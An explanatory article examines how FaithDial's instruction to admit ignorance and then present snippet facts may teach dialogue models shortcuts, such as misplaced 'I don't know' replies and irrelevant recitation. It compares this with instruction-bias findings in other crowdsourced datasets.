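# Annotation-guideline artifacts in crowdsourced dialogue data: how instructions to acknowledge ignorance teach models shortcuts

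## Knowledge-grounded dialogue and the artifacts of crowdsourced data

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a computer system should base each reply on a given piece of text, usually a sentence or two from an encyclopedia. Researchers train language models to do this on example conversations written or corrected by paid crowd workers, people who do small tasks online. The instructions often require workers to use only the text provided and to admit ignorance when it does not answer the question. Rules like these can leave an annotation artifact, a regularity in a dataset that comes from how people collected it and not from the task itself. A model trained on the workers' replies may learn to admit ignorance and recite facts without learning when either is appropriate.

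In an example from *CHARP*, a set of test conversations by Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), a person mentions early in a chat that their sister bakes for Ladurée in France. Some turns later, the person wonders whether she could work in a different country with great opportunities for bakers, and asks for suggestions. According to the text provided for the reply, France has 34,000 bakeries, and Germany, where bread is a significant part of the cuisine, has about 10,000. Someone who remembered the start of the chat would suggest Germany. The model, a base-sized version of Google's Flan-T5 that the researchers had trained further on the FaithDial dataset, repeated both figures and the point about German bread without suggesting a country. When the researchers added "other than France" to the question, the model left out the French figure but still gave the German one as a fact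 about bread rather than as advice.

### The task, and what "faithful" means

The task has three parts. The conversation history H is everything the two sides have written so far, including the latest question. The knowledge snippet K is the sentence or two of source text for the next reply, y. In the baker's case, the word "France" in H shows which half of K is relevant. Ghaddar and colleagues give the model the correct snippet instead of searching for it, so a failed search cannot cause a bad reply.

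Models learn the task by imitating human replies. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, write out the usual training objective, which with the symbols above is

L = −(1/m) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, H, K), summed over i = 1 to m.

Here y₁ to yₘ are the words or word fragments in the human-written reply. The loss L falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each one, given those before it, the history H and the snippet K. The formula has no term for whether the reply answers the question or why the human chose those words. If K alone is enough to predict most of y, training puts little pressure on the model to use H.

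*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a reply as faithful to a snippet K if one or more statements in K together entail it, meaning that the reply must be true if those statements are. The definition lists the dialogue history H as an input, but the condition itself mentions only K. The reply about French and German bakeries passes because K entails every part of it. The helpful reply has a weaker claim to being faithful, because "She could try moving to Germany" does not strictly follow from two statistics about bakeries. The snippet mentions no sister and contains no advice.

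In this literature, hallucination means content that the snippet does not support. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues count even a true statement as hallucinated if a reader cannot verify it from the snippet. They treat opinions and personal experiences the same way.

These researchers included relevance in their instructions, though not in the definition. Rashkin and colleagues require a reply to be faithful to the evidence and natural in the context of the conversation. The FaithDial team labeled a reply "uncooperative" if the snippet supported it but it did not suit the conversation, and told its workers to repair such replies.

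Rashkin and colleagues had already tried to reduce hallucination by adding control codes to a model's input. These markers steer the model towards replies that avoid first-person pronouns, share many words with the evidence and are entailed by it. Two linguists working with Dziri, Milton and colleagues checked 200 replies from a model of this type and judged 36% hallucinated, compared with 81.2% for GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, without the codes. But they also judged 42% uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the human replies in a sample of the training data. Most of the uncooperative replies copied large pieces of the snippet without adapting them to the conversation. The model had not been trained on FaithDial, so this copying can arise without FaithDial's instructions, and pushing a model hard towards overlap with the source can be enough to cause it.

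Later benchmarks tend to score the two qualities separately. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) require long replies in their FACTS Grounding benchmark to be fully grounded in a document and to fulfill the user's request. Judge models first disqualify replies that do not sufficiently address the request, then check the rest against the document (Google DeepMind, 2024). FaithDial is still in use, but the grading prompt in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) changes what counts as support. It accepts a claim if either the snippet or the dialogue history supports it, so a reply may mention that the sister works in France. The prompt's grounding rule still does not test whether the reply answers her sibling's question, so the reply that recites bakery counts would pass again.

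### Wizard of Wikipedia

FaithDial is a corrected version of an older dataset, *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018), then at Facebook AI Research, wanted chat systems that could draw on facts and still be engaging. They paired crowd workers and gave each a different role. One was a curious learner, called the apprentice in the original paper and the seeker in the FaithDial papers. The other was the wizard, who could see passages from Wikipedia that the learner could not.

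After the seeker wrote a message, a search system fetched the opening paragraphs of seven articles for each of the last two messages, plus the first ten sentences of the article on the conversation's topic. This produced about 61 candidate sentences. The wizard clicked on the one sentence most relevant to the reply they wanted to make, or on "no sentence used", which wizards chose 6.2% of the time. The wizard then typed a reply freely. Each person took at least four or five turns. Dinan and colleagues collected 22,311 conversations this way, with 201,999 turns in total.

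The procedure did not require wizards to stick to their chosen sentence when typing a reply. In fact, the researchers told them to craft a relevant reply from the text rather than simply parrot it, and to present the knowledge in a fun and engaging way if possible. The researchers took the topics from an earlier collection of invented personas, made up of lines like "I like to eat cheetos", and matched each line to a Wikipedia article. The resulting conversations are much closer to small talk that draws on an encyclopedia than to a reference service. Seekers asked a question in only 13.9% of their messages.

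Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues reprint a typical conversation. The seeker would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard has a sentence from Wikipedia about how a surfer rides on the forward or deep face of a moving wave. The wizard replies that they absolutely love to surf and that riding on the forward face of a wave is exhilarating, then asks if there are many sharks nearby. The wizard took the description of the wave from Wikipedia but added the love of surfing, which no encyclopedia could have supplied.

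Rashkin and colleagues see this as ordinary human behaviour, since people embellish and personalise a conversation even when discussing a document. They counted first-person language in 44% of the wizards' training replies, and an automatic classifier predicted that the evidence entailed only 23% of the replies. Dziri, Milton and colleagues put more weight on incentives, arguing that workers had little reason to stay with the snippet, so some ignored it, some used their own knowledge and some invented a persona. In their sample, 50.9% of the hallucinated replies disclosed feelings, opinions or experiences. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit the collection procedure.

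Several audits found unsupported content in most of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies they examined. Two linguists judged 200 randomly chosen replies and found it in 62%, though more than two thirds of those replies also contained supported content. Crowd workers then judged 4,000 replies and put the share at 74.4%. For FaithDial, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues extended the audit to the whole dataset and reported that 71.4% of replies were hallucinated and 20.9% were faithful. However, these audits judged the data by a standard that its makers had not set. Dinan and colleagues observed that their speakers exchanged a mixture of facts and personal feelings, and the aim was an engaging conversation.

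Wizard of Wikipedia was still the wrong data for training a system that only relays what a source contains. After training on it, GPT-2 without control codes hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies, well above the 62% in the human sample, so the model amplified the problem in its training data. To fix this, the FaithDial team had new workers rewrite the dataset's hallucinated replies using only the snippet, and admit ignorance where the snippet could not satisfy the seeker.

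That remedy was complicated by how the older data had been collected. Wizards had picked each snippet to suit the reply they wanted to write, not to answer the seeker's question. The new worker may include only what K supports, so when K doesn't answer a question such as "Do you surf?", the worker must say so.

### Artifacts, instruction bias and shortcuts

The term "annotation artifact" comes from work on natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence bears on another. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), workers read a sentence, the premise, and wrote three new ones, the hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. A system then has to say which of the three a given hypothesis is, which should be impossible without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*,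 Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The classifier could do this because workers often used "nobody" or "no" to contradict a premise, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" when the hypothesis had to be true.

Some of these habits may have come from the guidelines. The example shown to workers paired the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the true hypothesis that there are animals outdoors. Gururangan and colleagues think this example likely primed the workers. That is plausible but hard to prove from the finished corpus, since the premises were captions of personal photographs, many of which would show the outdoors anyway. A later replication somewhat strengthens the suspicion. *Hypothesis-only Biases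 in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) gave the original SNLI instructions to three language models instead of people. Classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, and many of the words that predicted the label, including "couch", appeared in the instructions.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "instruction bias" for artifacts that originate in the instructions given to crowdworkers or in the accompanying examples. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 36% of the example questions shown to workers began with "What is the name", as did about 59% of the questions the workers wrote. Parmar and colleagues worry that a model may learn the dataset creator's instructions instead of the task. Their evidence concerns phrasing that workers copied without being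 told to, whereas FaithDial's instructions explicitly asked for the behaviour in question.

An artifact does harm when a model relies on it as a shortcut, a rule that scores well on a dataset without performing the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify by position instead of shape. New pictures with the same arrangement don't reveal this, because both rules give the same answers. The network fails only when the shapes appear in different positions. Dialogue datasets carry the same risk because the test set usually comes from the same workers, following the same instructions, as the training set.

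Gururangan and colleagues also point out that artifacts lie in the distribution of examples, in which kinds are common and which are missing, and do not make any particular example incorrect. This applies with some force to FaithDial. A worker who admits that the snippet has no information about whether the wizard surfs has written a good reply, but ten thousand such replies can still teach a model something wrong.

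### The claim in two steps

The case against instructing annotators to acknowledge ignorance is that the instruction shapes what they write, and models then learn the resulting pattern instead of the judgement the instruction called for.

Blaming the instructions for a model's shortcut requires showing both that they caused the pattern in the data and that the same model behaves better without that data. Instructions are meant to shape what people write, so a dataset full of admissions of ignorance is not faulty if every admission is apt and models learn when to make one. A model's bad reply doesn't prove much about the instructions either, because the model may be too small to follow a long conversation, or its training may reward overlap with the source, as the control codes did.

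One of two suspect patterns in FaithDial is the misplaced admission of ignorance. In another CHARP conversation, the seeker has been chatting about cupcakes and asks for the most popular topping. The snippet lists pepperoni for pizza, and chocolate icing and sprinkles for cupcakes. A version of Meta's Llama 2 that Ghaddar and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on FaithDial answered, "I couldn't say, but I know that pizza's most popular topping is pepperoni." Ghaddar and colleagues link this type of error directly to FaithDial's annotation guide.

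The other pattern is presenting the snippet whether or not it fits, as in the reply about the bakeries. A reply may paraphrase the whole snippet, including the irrelevant part, or only the irrelevant part.

A single rule in the FaithDial instructions could lead models both to claim ignorance when they have the answer and to recite facts nobody asked for. When a question was unanswerable, the rule told workers to write a fallback reply that admits not knowing and then offers facts from the snippet. To judge whether such a reply was justified, a worker had to compare the snippet with the seeker's question, often in light of the earlier conversation. The dataset records only the reply, so a model that learns to reproduce the wording without making the comparison will sometimes make each of these errors.

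## What FaithDial's annotators were told and what they wrote

FaithDial's workers went through the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations one wizard reply at a time. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues chose editing over collecting new conversations because the old ones still contained some usable material, correcting a reply is faster than writing one, and a hallucinated reply paired with its correction can serve as training data. They discarded conversations in which the wizard had relied on personal knowledge instead of a snippet, and kept only those the seeker had started. The budget covered only 44% of the training conversations, but they used all the validation and test conversations that qualified. The finished dataset has 5,649 conversations.

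The wizard also changed from a person to a bot. Besides keeping to the snippet and admitting ignorance where necessary, the bot had to be conversational, using natural phrasing, asking follow-up questions and inviting the seeker's opinions.

### The editing procedure

For each reply, a worker first decided whether the snippet supported it. To guide this decision, the worker gave the reply one or more labels, such as hallucination, entailment (meaning supported), generic or uncooperative. The worker also labeled the reply's role in the conversation, such as disclosing an experience, stating a fact or asking a question. How the worker then edited the reply depended on the problem.

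Workers replaced any unsupported content in a reply with content the snippet supported. They had to paraphrase the snippet as much as possible without changing its meaning, and an automatic check looked for copied segments. They had to add content from the snippet to generic replies such as "That's nice". They also repaired uncooperative replies and edited the seeker's next message if it no longer made sense after the new reply.

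FaithDial's guidelines put the rule about admitting ignorance under the heading of hallucination. After admitting ignorance, the wizard was to continue the conversation "by presenting the given knowledge in an engaging manner."

This rule is in the main text of the FaithDial paper, but the task form in its appendix does not state it explicitly. On the form, workers answered yes-or-no questions, including whether a question or opinion from the seeker had triggered the unsupported content. They then rewrote the reply to be informative, cooperative and relevant to the previous message, using only facts from the snippet and paraphrasing them. The form mentions neither ignorance nor what to do when the snippet does not answer a question.

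The workers may instead have learned the rule from the researchers' detailed examples, practice rounds over several months and emails about their mistakes. They could also have arrived at fallback replies by themselves. A worker who has to be informative, use only the snippet and not ignore the question has few options when the snippet doesn't answer it. An admission followed by a fact from the snippet meets every condition on the form. If the workers reasoned this way, the other requirements would have led to much the same replies without the guidelines' sentence about ignorance.

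### An edited conversation

In the surfing conversation, the original wizard answered "Do you surf?" by claiming to love it. In the edited version, the wizard says that it can't surf because it is only a virtual bot, and that it is sorry the seeker is terrified of sharks. It then continues with "However, did you know that" and defines a surfer as someone who can ride on the forward or deep face of a wave, which typically carries them toward the shore.

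The worker removed the invented love of surfing and added some sympathy, as the researchers had encouraged workers to do when a seeker mentioned something very unfortunate. The rest of the reply paraphrases the snippet, a definition of surfing. The seeker had just said they would love to learn to surf, so they probably knew what a surfer was, but the reply needed content that the snippet supported, and the snippet contained only the definition.

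The bot gives a complete answer by saying that it cannot surf, so strictly speaking it isn't admitting ignorance. The snippet doesn't mention bots, so under the formal definition of faithfulness, "I'm just your virtual bot" has no more support than "I absolutely love to surf". The researchers evidently made an exception for statements about being a bot or not knowing something, which is sensible because these statements are true of the character. The exception also gave workers a small stock of phrases they could use whatever the snippet contained.

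The seeker's next message originally asked where the wizard liked to surf. That question no longer made sense, so the worker replaced it with one about whether there are waves outside the ocean. The next snippet happens to mention standing waves in lakes and rivers, and in the edited reply the wizard says "For sure there is" and describes them. Both edited replies paraphrase their snippets, but only the one about lakes and rivers answers the seeker's question.

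### Why the admission comes with a fact

Several parts of the FaithDial guidelines discouraged workers from writing only "I don't know." The labels followed a scheme from Dziri, Milton and colleagues, which gives "I'm not sure about that" as an example of a generic reply. Workers had to enrich generic replies with content from the snippet, so they would have had to add to a bare admission of ignorance. Such an admission also fails the formal definition of faithfulness, which requires a reply to be based on at least one statement in the snippet.

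The categories go back to *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, in which Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) collected human labels for about 12,000 replies written by dialogue models. They also counted "I don't know about that" as generic, but they did not want evaluations to treat such replies as harshly as false or unsupported ones, because they thought it better in real use for a model to acknowledge its ignorance than to hallucinate. FaithDial used the same category as a reason to edit a reply.

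The FaithDial team's stated reason for adding facts was to avoid interrupting the flow of the conversation. This works well in some rows of the Hugging Face copy of the dataset. In one, the seeker wonders whether Maine Coon cats do better in a cold climate because of all their fur. The original wizard had replied that they may well prefer cooler temperatures, which was not in the snippet. In the edited reply, the wizard doesn't know, but says that the cats have a two-layered coat with a silky undercoat, from which the seeker can draw a conclusion.

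Other additions don't help the seeker. In another conversation on Hugging Face, about a chain of candy stores, the seeker asks whether the stores have nougat. The edited wizard replies, "I couldn't really say, but they're owned by the daughter of Ralph Lauren". The snippet for a fallback reply is assumed not to contain the answer, so it contains something useful only by chance, but the rule required workers to present it regardless.

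Some wizards had written replies like these before FaithDial existed. Dziri, Milton and colleagues reprint a Wizard of Wikipedia conversation in which the seeker wonders where dragons originated. The wizard replies that they aren't sure, but know that the dragon is a legendary creature in the myths of many cultures. The researchers labeled this reply as supported. FaithDial's guidelines later made this kind of fallback the prescribed response to a whole class of questions.

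Workers did not always apply the rule well. After learning that some modern cardigans have no buttons, one seeker asks what the old version was like. The snippet describes a cardigan as a knitted garment with an open front. The edited reply reads, "I don't really know, but it's a knitted sweater with an open front." The worker may have been cautious because the snippet doesn't mention an old version by name, but the reply claims not to know and then gives a reasonable answer.

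A more serious problem arises when the wizard claims not to know a fact given one turn earlier. In a conversation about heartbreak, the wizard mentions that heartbreak can, in rare cases, physically damage the heart. The seeker then asks whether it can lead to serious medical complications. The new snippet only links the pain of a broken heart to the survival instinct, so the edited wizard replies, "I don't know if it is serious or not", and then gives the point about survival. The worker followed the rules, because only the current snippet counted as a source. But the reply gives a model a direct example of ignoring the conversation history when it contains the answer.

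These conversations come from the test split, and there are too few of them to tell how common such cases are. But they show that annotators could follow the guidelines carefully and still write an admission of ignorance that makes little sense in context.

### How many fallback replies there are

Ten trained workers edited the dataset. To qualify, they had to answer 20 questions correctly and then do well in a pilot round. A linguistics student checked about ten tasks per worker each day and rejected poor work. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies (21,447) and 28.1% of the seeker's messages. Each worker changed more than 2,100 wizard replies on average, so one person's favorite way of admitting ignorance could appear many times.

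The editing clearly succeeded by the researchers' main measure, which was whether the snippet supported the reply. Three new workers judged 500 edited replies, and the majority found 94.4% of them faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original Wizard of Wikipedia. The researchers did not report a similar check of whether each admission of ignorance was justified.

To measure how often fallback replies occur, a linguist annotated 45 randomly chosen conversations and found that 48% of them contained messages the snippet could not answer. The researchers report that "on average 33%" of the wizard's replies within the same conversation were fallback replies.

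This wording leaves it unclear what share of all the wizard's replies are fallback replies. If the 33% is an average over all 45 conversations, the share is about a third. If it applies only to the 48% with unanswerable messages, the share is about 16% (0.48 × 0.33 ≈ 0.16). In a dataset with roughly 25,300 wizard replies, that is about 8,400 fallback replies in the first case and about 4,000 in the second.

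The lower figure seems more likely. For the average over all conversations to reach 33%, the wizard would have to fall back in more than two thirds of its replies in the affected conversations. The heartbreak conversation may come close to that rate, but the rate would be strange as an average. Dziri's doctoral thesis, *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (2023), repeats the original wording without clarifying it. Even a precise figure from 45 conversations and one annotator would be a rough estimate.

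Half of the fallback replies followed objective questions about the topic, such as the one about nougat. Personal questions to the wizard accounted for 30% and opinions for 20%. The objective questions matter most here because whether a model can answer them depends on what the snippet contains, which changes from turn to turn. A model can learn to disclaim personal experience, such as having surfed, without looking at the snippet.

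### How a word can replace the comparison

A model may be able to predict many fallback replies more easily from the wording of the question than by comparing the question with the snippet. In one FaithDial conversation, the seeker asks, "Have you seen Gone with the wind?" and the wizard says in the edited reply that it is a bot and can't watch movies. Two turns later, the seeker asks, "Can you tell me who the actors were in the movie?" and the wizard names Clark Gable and Vivien Leigh. Both questions contain "you", but only the first is about the wizard.

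A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead a model. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 wizard replies, and the seeker's message contains "you" in 300 cases. Workers wrote fallback replies to 120 of those 300 messages and to 40 of the other 700. The fallback rate is then 40% when "you" is present and about 6% when it is not, even if all 160 fallback replies are justified.

A model can use this difference without reading the snippet. In predicting only whether a response opens with an admission, a model that always assumes the overall rate of 16% has an average loss of about 0.44, using the training formula from the background section. If it takes "you" into account, the loss falls to about 0.36.

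If the workers were consistent, a model could bring the loss close to zero by comparing the snippet with the question. Training therefore still rewards that comparison, and a capable model may well learn it. But a single word is much easier to detect than whether a passage answers a question, especially when answering also requires earlier parts of the conversation. The model may rely on the word when it cannot make the comparison.

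Suppose a model relies only on the word "you" and admits ignorance at the rates it has learned. Workers admitted ignorance in 120 (40%) of their replies to the 300 messages with "you" and gave ordinary replies to the other 180. The model would claim ignorance in 72 of those 180 cases and fail to admit it in 72 of the 120 where it should, so the total number of admissions would look right. If the model always chose the likelier opening, "you" alone would never make it admit ignorance, since 40% is less than half, although several cues together could raise the probability.

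Reciting the snippet is even easier to learn. Workers had to use snippet content when they corrected a hallucination, enriched a generic reply or wrote a fallback reply. A paraphrase of the snippet is therefore a good prediction almost regardless of the question, so a model gains little from learning whether the snippet fits.

### What the dataset achieved

FaithDial greatly reduced the problem its makers set out to solve. They trained T5, a Google language model, on each dataset and tested both versions on FaithDial's test conversations. The Critic is a classifier they trained on the project's labeled and edited replies. For the human evaluation, three people rated each of 200 replies per model and scored the faithful ones for other qualities from 1 to 4.

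| Measure | T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 trained on FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated replies, according to the Critic | 46.5% | 4.3% |
| Hallucinated replies, according to people | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| Cooperativeness | 2.97 | 3.63 |
| Engagingness | 1.72 | 2.33 |
| Abstractiveness (using the snippet in a novel way) | 1.95 | 2.43 |

Human judges found a smaller drop in hallucination than the Critic did, but it was still more than half. The model had about a third as much training data. When the researchers tested the same two kinds of model on the original Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, people again judged about half as many replies hallucinated, 24.2% compared with 48.0%.

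The higher cooperativeness score is evidence against the idea that FaithDial teaches models only to recite facts. If the replies had routinely ignored the seeker, the raters should have noticed. However, the researchers defined a cooperative reply as one that is coherent with the previous turn and not misleading or unhelpful. A reply can be all of that and still miss something from three turns earlier. The raters also scored only faithful replies, so the two averages cover different selections of replies.

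Cooperativeness fell instead when the researchers tested the FaithDial-trained T5 on two unfamiliar datasets, TopicalChat (various topics) and CMU-DoG (films). Compared with T5 models trained on those datasets, it reduced hallucination from 71.4% to 41.0% on TopicalChat and from 68.4% to 48.4% on CMU-DoG. Cooperativeness fell from 3.53 to 3.07 on TopicalChat and from 3.43 to 3.29 on CMU-DoG.

One of the TopicalChat replies closely follows FaithDial's fallback pattern. The seeker mentions that the University of Iowa's locker room is painted pink and wonders why. The source text confirms the color but does not explain it. The model's reply begins "I don't know honestly," calls a pink room interesting, and then changes the subject by asking whether the seeker knew that the highest score in football dates from 1916. The edited wizard changed the subject in much the same way with the owner of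 the candy stores. The admission is correct, and the fact about 1916 comes from the source. The model was not trained on TopicalChat, so it had carried the pattern over to a new kind of conversation.

To test the behavior that the ignorance rule was meant to produce, the researchers also selected 200 unanswerable questions from the test data and asked three annotators whether each model's reply was appropriate. A model trained on FaithDial replied appropriately to 83.2% of them, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia.

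The two models differed in training method as well as data. The FaithDial model used InfoNCE, an additional objective that trains a model to distinguish faithful replies from hallucinated ones. Wizard of Wikipedia alone lacked the faithful examples InfoNCE needed, so the model trained on it used loss truncation, which drops training examples with a high loss. But among models trained on FaithDial, the training method changed the human-judged hallucination rate by only a few points. The data therefore probably explain most of the 50-point gap, although the experiment can't confirm this.

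A larger gap in the test is that all 200 questions were unanswerable. A model that began every reply with "I don't know, but" and then paraphrased the snippet would probably have scored close to 100%, even though it would have been useless for questions that the snippet did answer. The result therefore shows that the FaithDial model usually responds well when it lacks the answer, but doesn't show whether it can recognize those cases.

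Testing that would require a matching set of answerable questions and a count of how often the model claims ignorance on them. Ghaddar and colleagues later gave this error, which appears in the cupcake conversation, its own category.

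## How instructions and interfaces leave patterns in other datasets

Dziri and colleagues gave all of FaithDial's workers the same guidelines, so there is no version of the dataset collected without the rule about admitting ignorance to compare it with. For other datasets, researchers have compared what workers wrote with the examples in their instructions, or given different workers different instructions. Most of this research is about how instructions affect the data, though some of it also covers the effect on trained models.

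### Example questions and the questions workers write

Parmar and colleagues conducted the widest survey, examining the instructions for 14 datasets, mostly for question answering. To find a dominant pattern in each dataset's example questions, they listed recurring sequences of two or more words, merged those that had similar meanings or shared most of their words, and kept the most frequent one. They then used a simple text search to count how many of the workers' own questions contained it.

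MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, has a section on how long events last. The instructions for that section gave three example questions, all beginning with "how long did". Parmar and colleagues searched for a broader pattern, "how long" followed by any auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "does", and found it in 87.6% of the section's questions. Workers could just as well have written "What is the duration of" or "For how much time".

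In ClariQ, a collection of questions a system might ask to clarify a request, 13 of the 18 examples contained "are you", "would you" or "do you", as did 85% of the training questions and 89% of the test questions. Quoref's "What is the name" questions were also about as common in the test set (60%) as in the training set (57%), so a model would not score lower on the test for relying on the pattern.

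Across all the datasets, an average of 72.7% of the instruction examples shared the dominant pattern, as did about 60% of the collected items. These averages probably overstate how much workers copied. MC-TACO is counted five times, once for each section, and the two or three examples in each section all share the same pattern. Counting it once lowers the average for the instructions to about 65%. Some patterns are also so broad that most English questions fit them, and workers would use them without instructions. The pattern for DuoRC, a set of questions about film plots, is "how", "what" or "who" plus an auxiliary verb. In MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset, the dominant pattern is "what" plus an auxiliary verb, which appears in only one example in seven but about 40% of the workers' questions.

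Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, and that each dataset's pattern matches its own instructions. This is a fair point for narrow patterns such as "how long". But they acknowledge that they had no naturally occurring questions for comparison, so they could not say how far the crowdsourced questions depart from normal usage.

### Experiments that changed the instructions

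To test the cause directly, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in natural language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, one from MC-TACO (event duration) and one from Quoref. One version of the instructions included examples and the other did not.

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Event-duration questions with "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Quoref questions with "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |
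| Different patterns among event-duration questions | 4 | 10 |
| Different patterns among Quoref questions | 5 | 9 |

The column without examples gives a rough idea of how people phrase such questions on their own. More than a third of those questions used "How long", which is a natural choice. The examples raised that share by 30 percentage points.

The experiment is too small to give precise figures. Ten people writing five questions each produce at most 50 questions per task and version, so one person's habits can shift the result by several points. The participants were also graduate students in the field, not crowd workers paid by the task. Students may have known what the researchers were looking for, while paid workers have more reason to copy an example and move on. Parmar and colleagues do not report how they divided the students between the two versions, or whether the same students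 answered both.

Two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the platform that FaithDial also used, support the result. For *HappyDB* (2018), a collection of short descriptions of happy moments, researchers first gathered 300 moments with instructions that included five positive examples, such as a son's hug in the morning. Words from those examples appeared 213 times in the workers' answers. When the researchers removed the positive examples and gathered another 300 moments, the same words appeared 126 times, a statistically significant drop (p < 0.001). They then collected the rest of their 100,000 moments without positive examples. They kept the negative examples, which reduced the number of poor answers but had no other noticeable effect on content.

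However, leaving out examples is not always the best choice. Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, asked workers to reword sentences and changed one feature of the task at a time. They measured variety with PINC, a score that rises as a paraphrase shares fewer word sequences with the original. Paraphrases scored 55 when both examples changed only individual words, 63 with no examples, and 68 when the examples changed both words and sentence structure. The difference between 63 and 68 was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the problem was the narrowness of the examples. The more varied paraphrases were less accurate. The right meaning was kept in 90% of paraphrases with the word-only examples, 84% with no examples, and 74% with the broader examples. A bonus payment for original answers made little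 difference.

All these workers copied from examples, but Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, studied the wording of the guidelines, which is closer to FaithDial's case. They used CCPE-M, a set of conversations in which trained assistants, posing as a computer system, ask people about their taste in films. Forms of "like" make up 20 of the 324 words in the guidelines. The assistants used the word in their first message in 72% of the conversations, and when they did, 58% of the users repeated it in their first reply. In a separate test with 120 crowd workers' responses, people who were asked a question containing "like", "love" or "prefer" tended to answer with the same verb.

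Hansen and Søgaard also examined Taskmaster-1, which used two sets of guidelines for conversations about booking cinema tickets. One put the film first, then the city and the theater, and the other reversed the order. Speakers mentioned the film before the city in 75% of conversations under the first guideline and 57% under the second. Hansen and Søgaard see this as a clear influence, but the rest of their figures are less supportive. Speakers named the film before the theater in 88% of conversations under the first guideline and 86% under the second, even though the second put the theater first. People seem to have followed the guideline's order only when it felt natural.

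Replacing workers with language models does not remove the problem. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave models biased example records about criminal reoffending and asked for new ones. The bias carried over even when the researchers asked only for "two realistic samples" and did not tell the models to imitate the examples.

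### What the patterns do to models

Parmar and colleagues next trained models on seven of the datasets and scored them with F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. When the training data contained only questions with the dominant pattern, the smaller models averaged 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. The larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0. The researchers conclude from this smaller gap that larger models are generally less sensitive to instruction bias.

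This comparison is not quite even because only the smaller models' average includes DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers in a text. DROP had by far the largest gap (75.7 against 31.8). The researchers used a specialized model for it instead of T5 and did not test a larger one. The following averages cover only the six datasets on which they tested both sizes of T5.

| Training data | T5 size | Test questions with the pattern | Other test questions |
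|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions with the pattern | Base | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| Only questions with the pattern | Large | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| All training questions | Base | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| All training questions | Large | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The gap is still smaller for the larger model and for a model trained on all the questions. Size mattered less for BART, another language model of the same period. After training on all the data, both versions of BART scored about 10% lower on questions without the pattern.

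The DROP results also suggest that these gaps can come from a lack of varied training examples as well as from a shortcut. The pattern in DROP is "how many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns", so a model trained only on questions with the pattern had probably learned little about questions that call for a name. After training on the full dataset, the model scored 78.9 on questions without the pattern, slightly better than on those with it. A modest number of other questions in the training data may be enough to close the gap.

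Hansen and Søgaard found a similar mixture of causes. They trained BERT, a language model often used for classifying text, to recognize statements of preference in CCPE-M, and it reached an F1 score of 79.1. Replacing "like" with "love" in the test sentences barely changed the score, while replacing it with "am out of this world passionate about" lowered the score by 5.3 points. On Reddit comments about films, the score was 13.2 points lower. When they varied the word "like" in the training data, the score on the Reddit comments rose by only 1.6 points. The guidelines' emphasis on "like" therefore explains a small part of the difficulty with Reddit, and other differences between the two kinds of text probably explain most of it.

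### What annotators see on the screen

The layout of a task can affect the data even when the instructions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a labeling task that used the same 3,000 tweets, definitions and examples. Annotators who judged hate speech and offensive language together on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Those who judged all their tweets for hate speech first, and then for offensive language, marked 33.5%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than any count of patterns in a finished dataset.

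Kern and colleagues trained a separate BERT model on the labels from each version. The models disagreed about some tweets, but they did no better when tested on labels from the same version of the task as their training labels.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with seven language models as annotators, using the same tweets and 12 versions of the task. The share of tweets labeled hateful or offensive had a standard deviation across versions of 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points for the models, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 for the human annotators. The models' versions differed in more ways, such as having them label six tweets at once, so the comparison is slightly biased against them. The models were still very consistent when they repeated the same version, so a researcher who tested only one design would not have noticed this variation.

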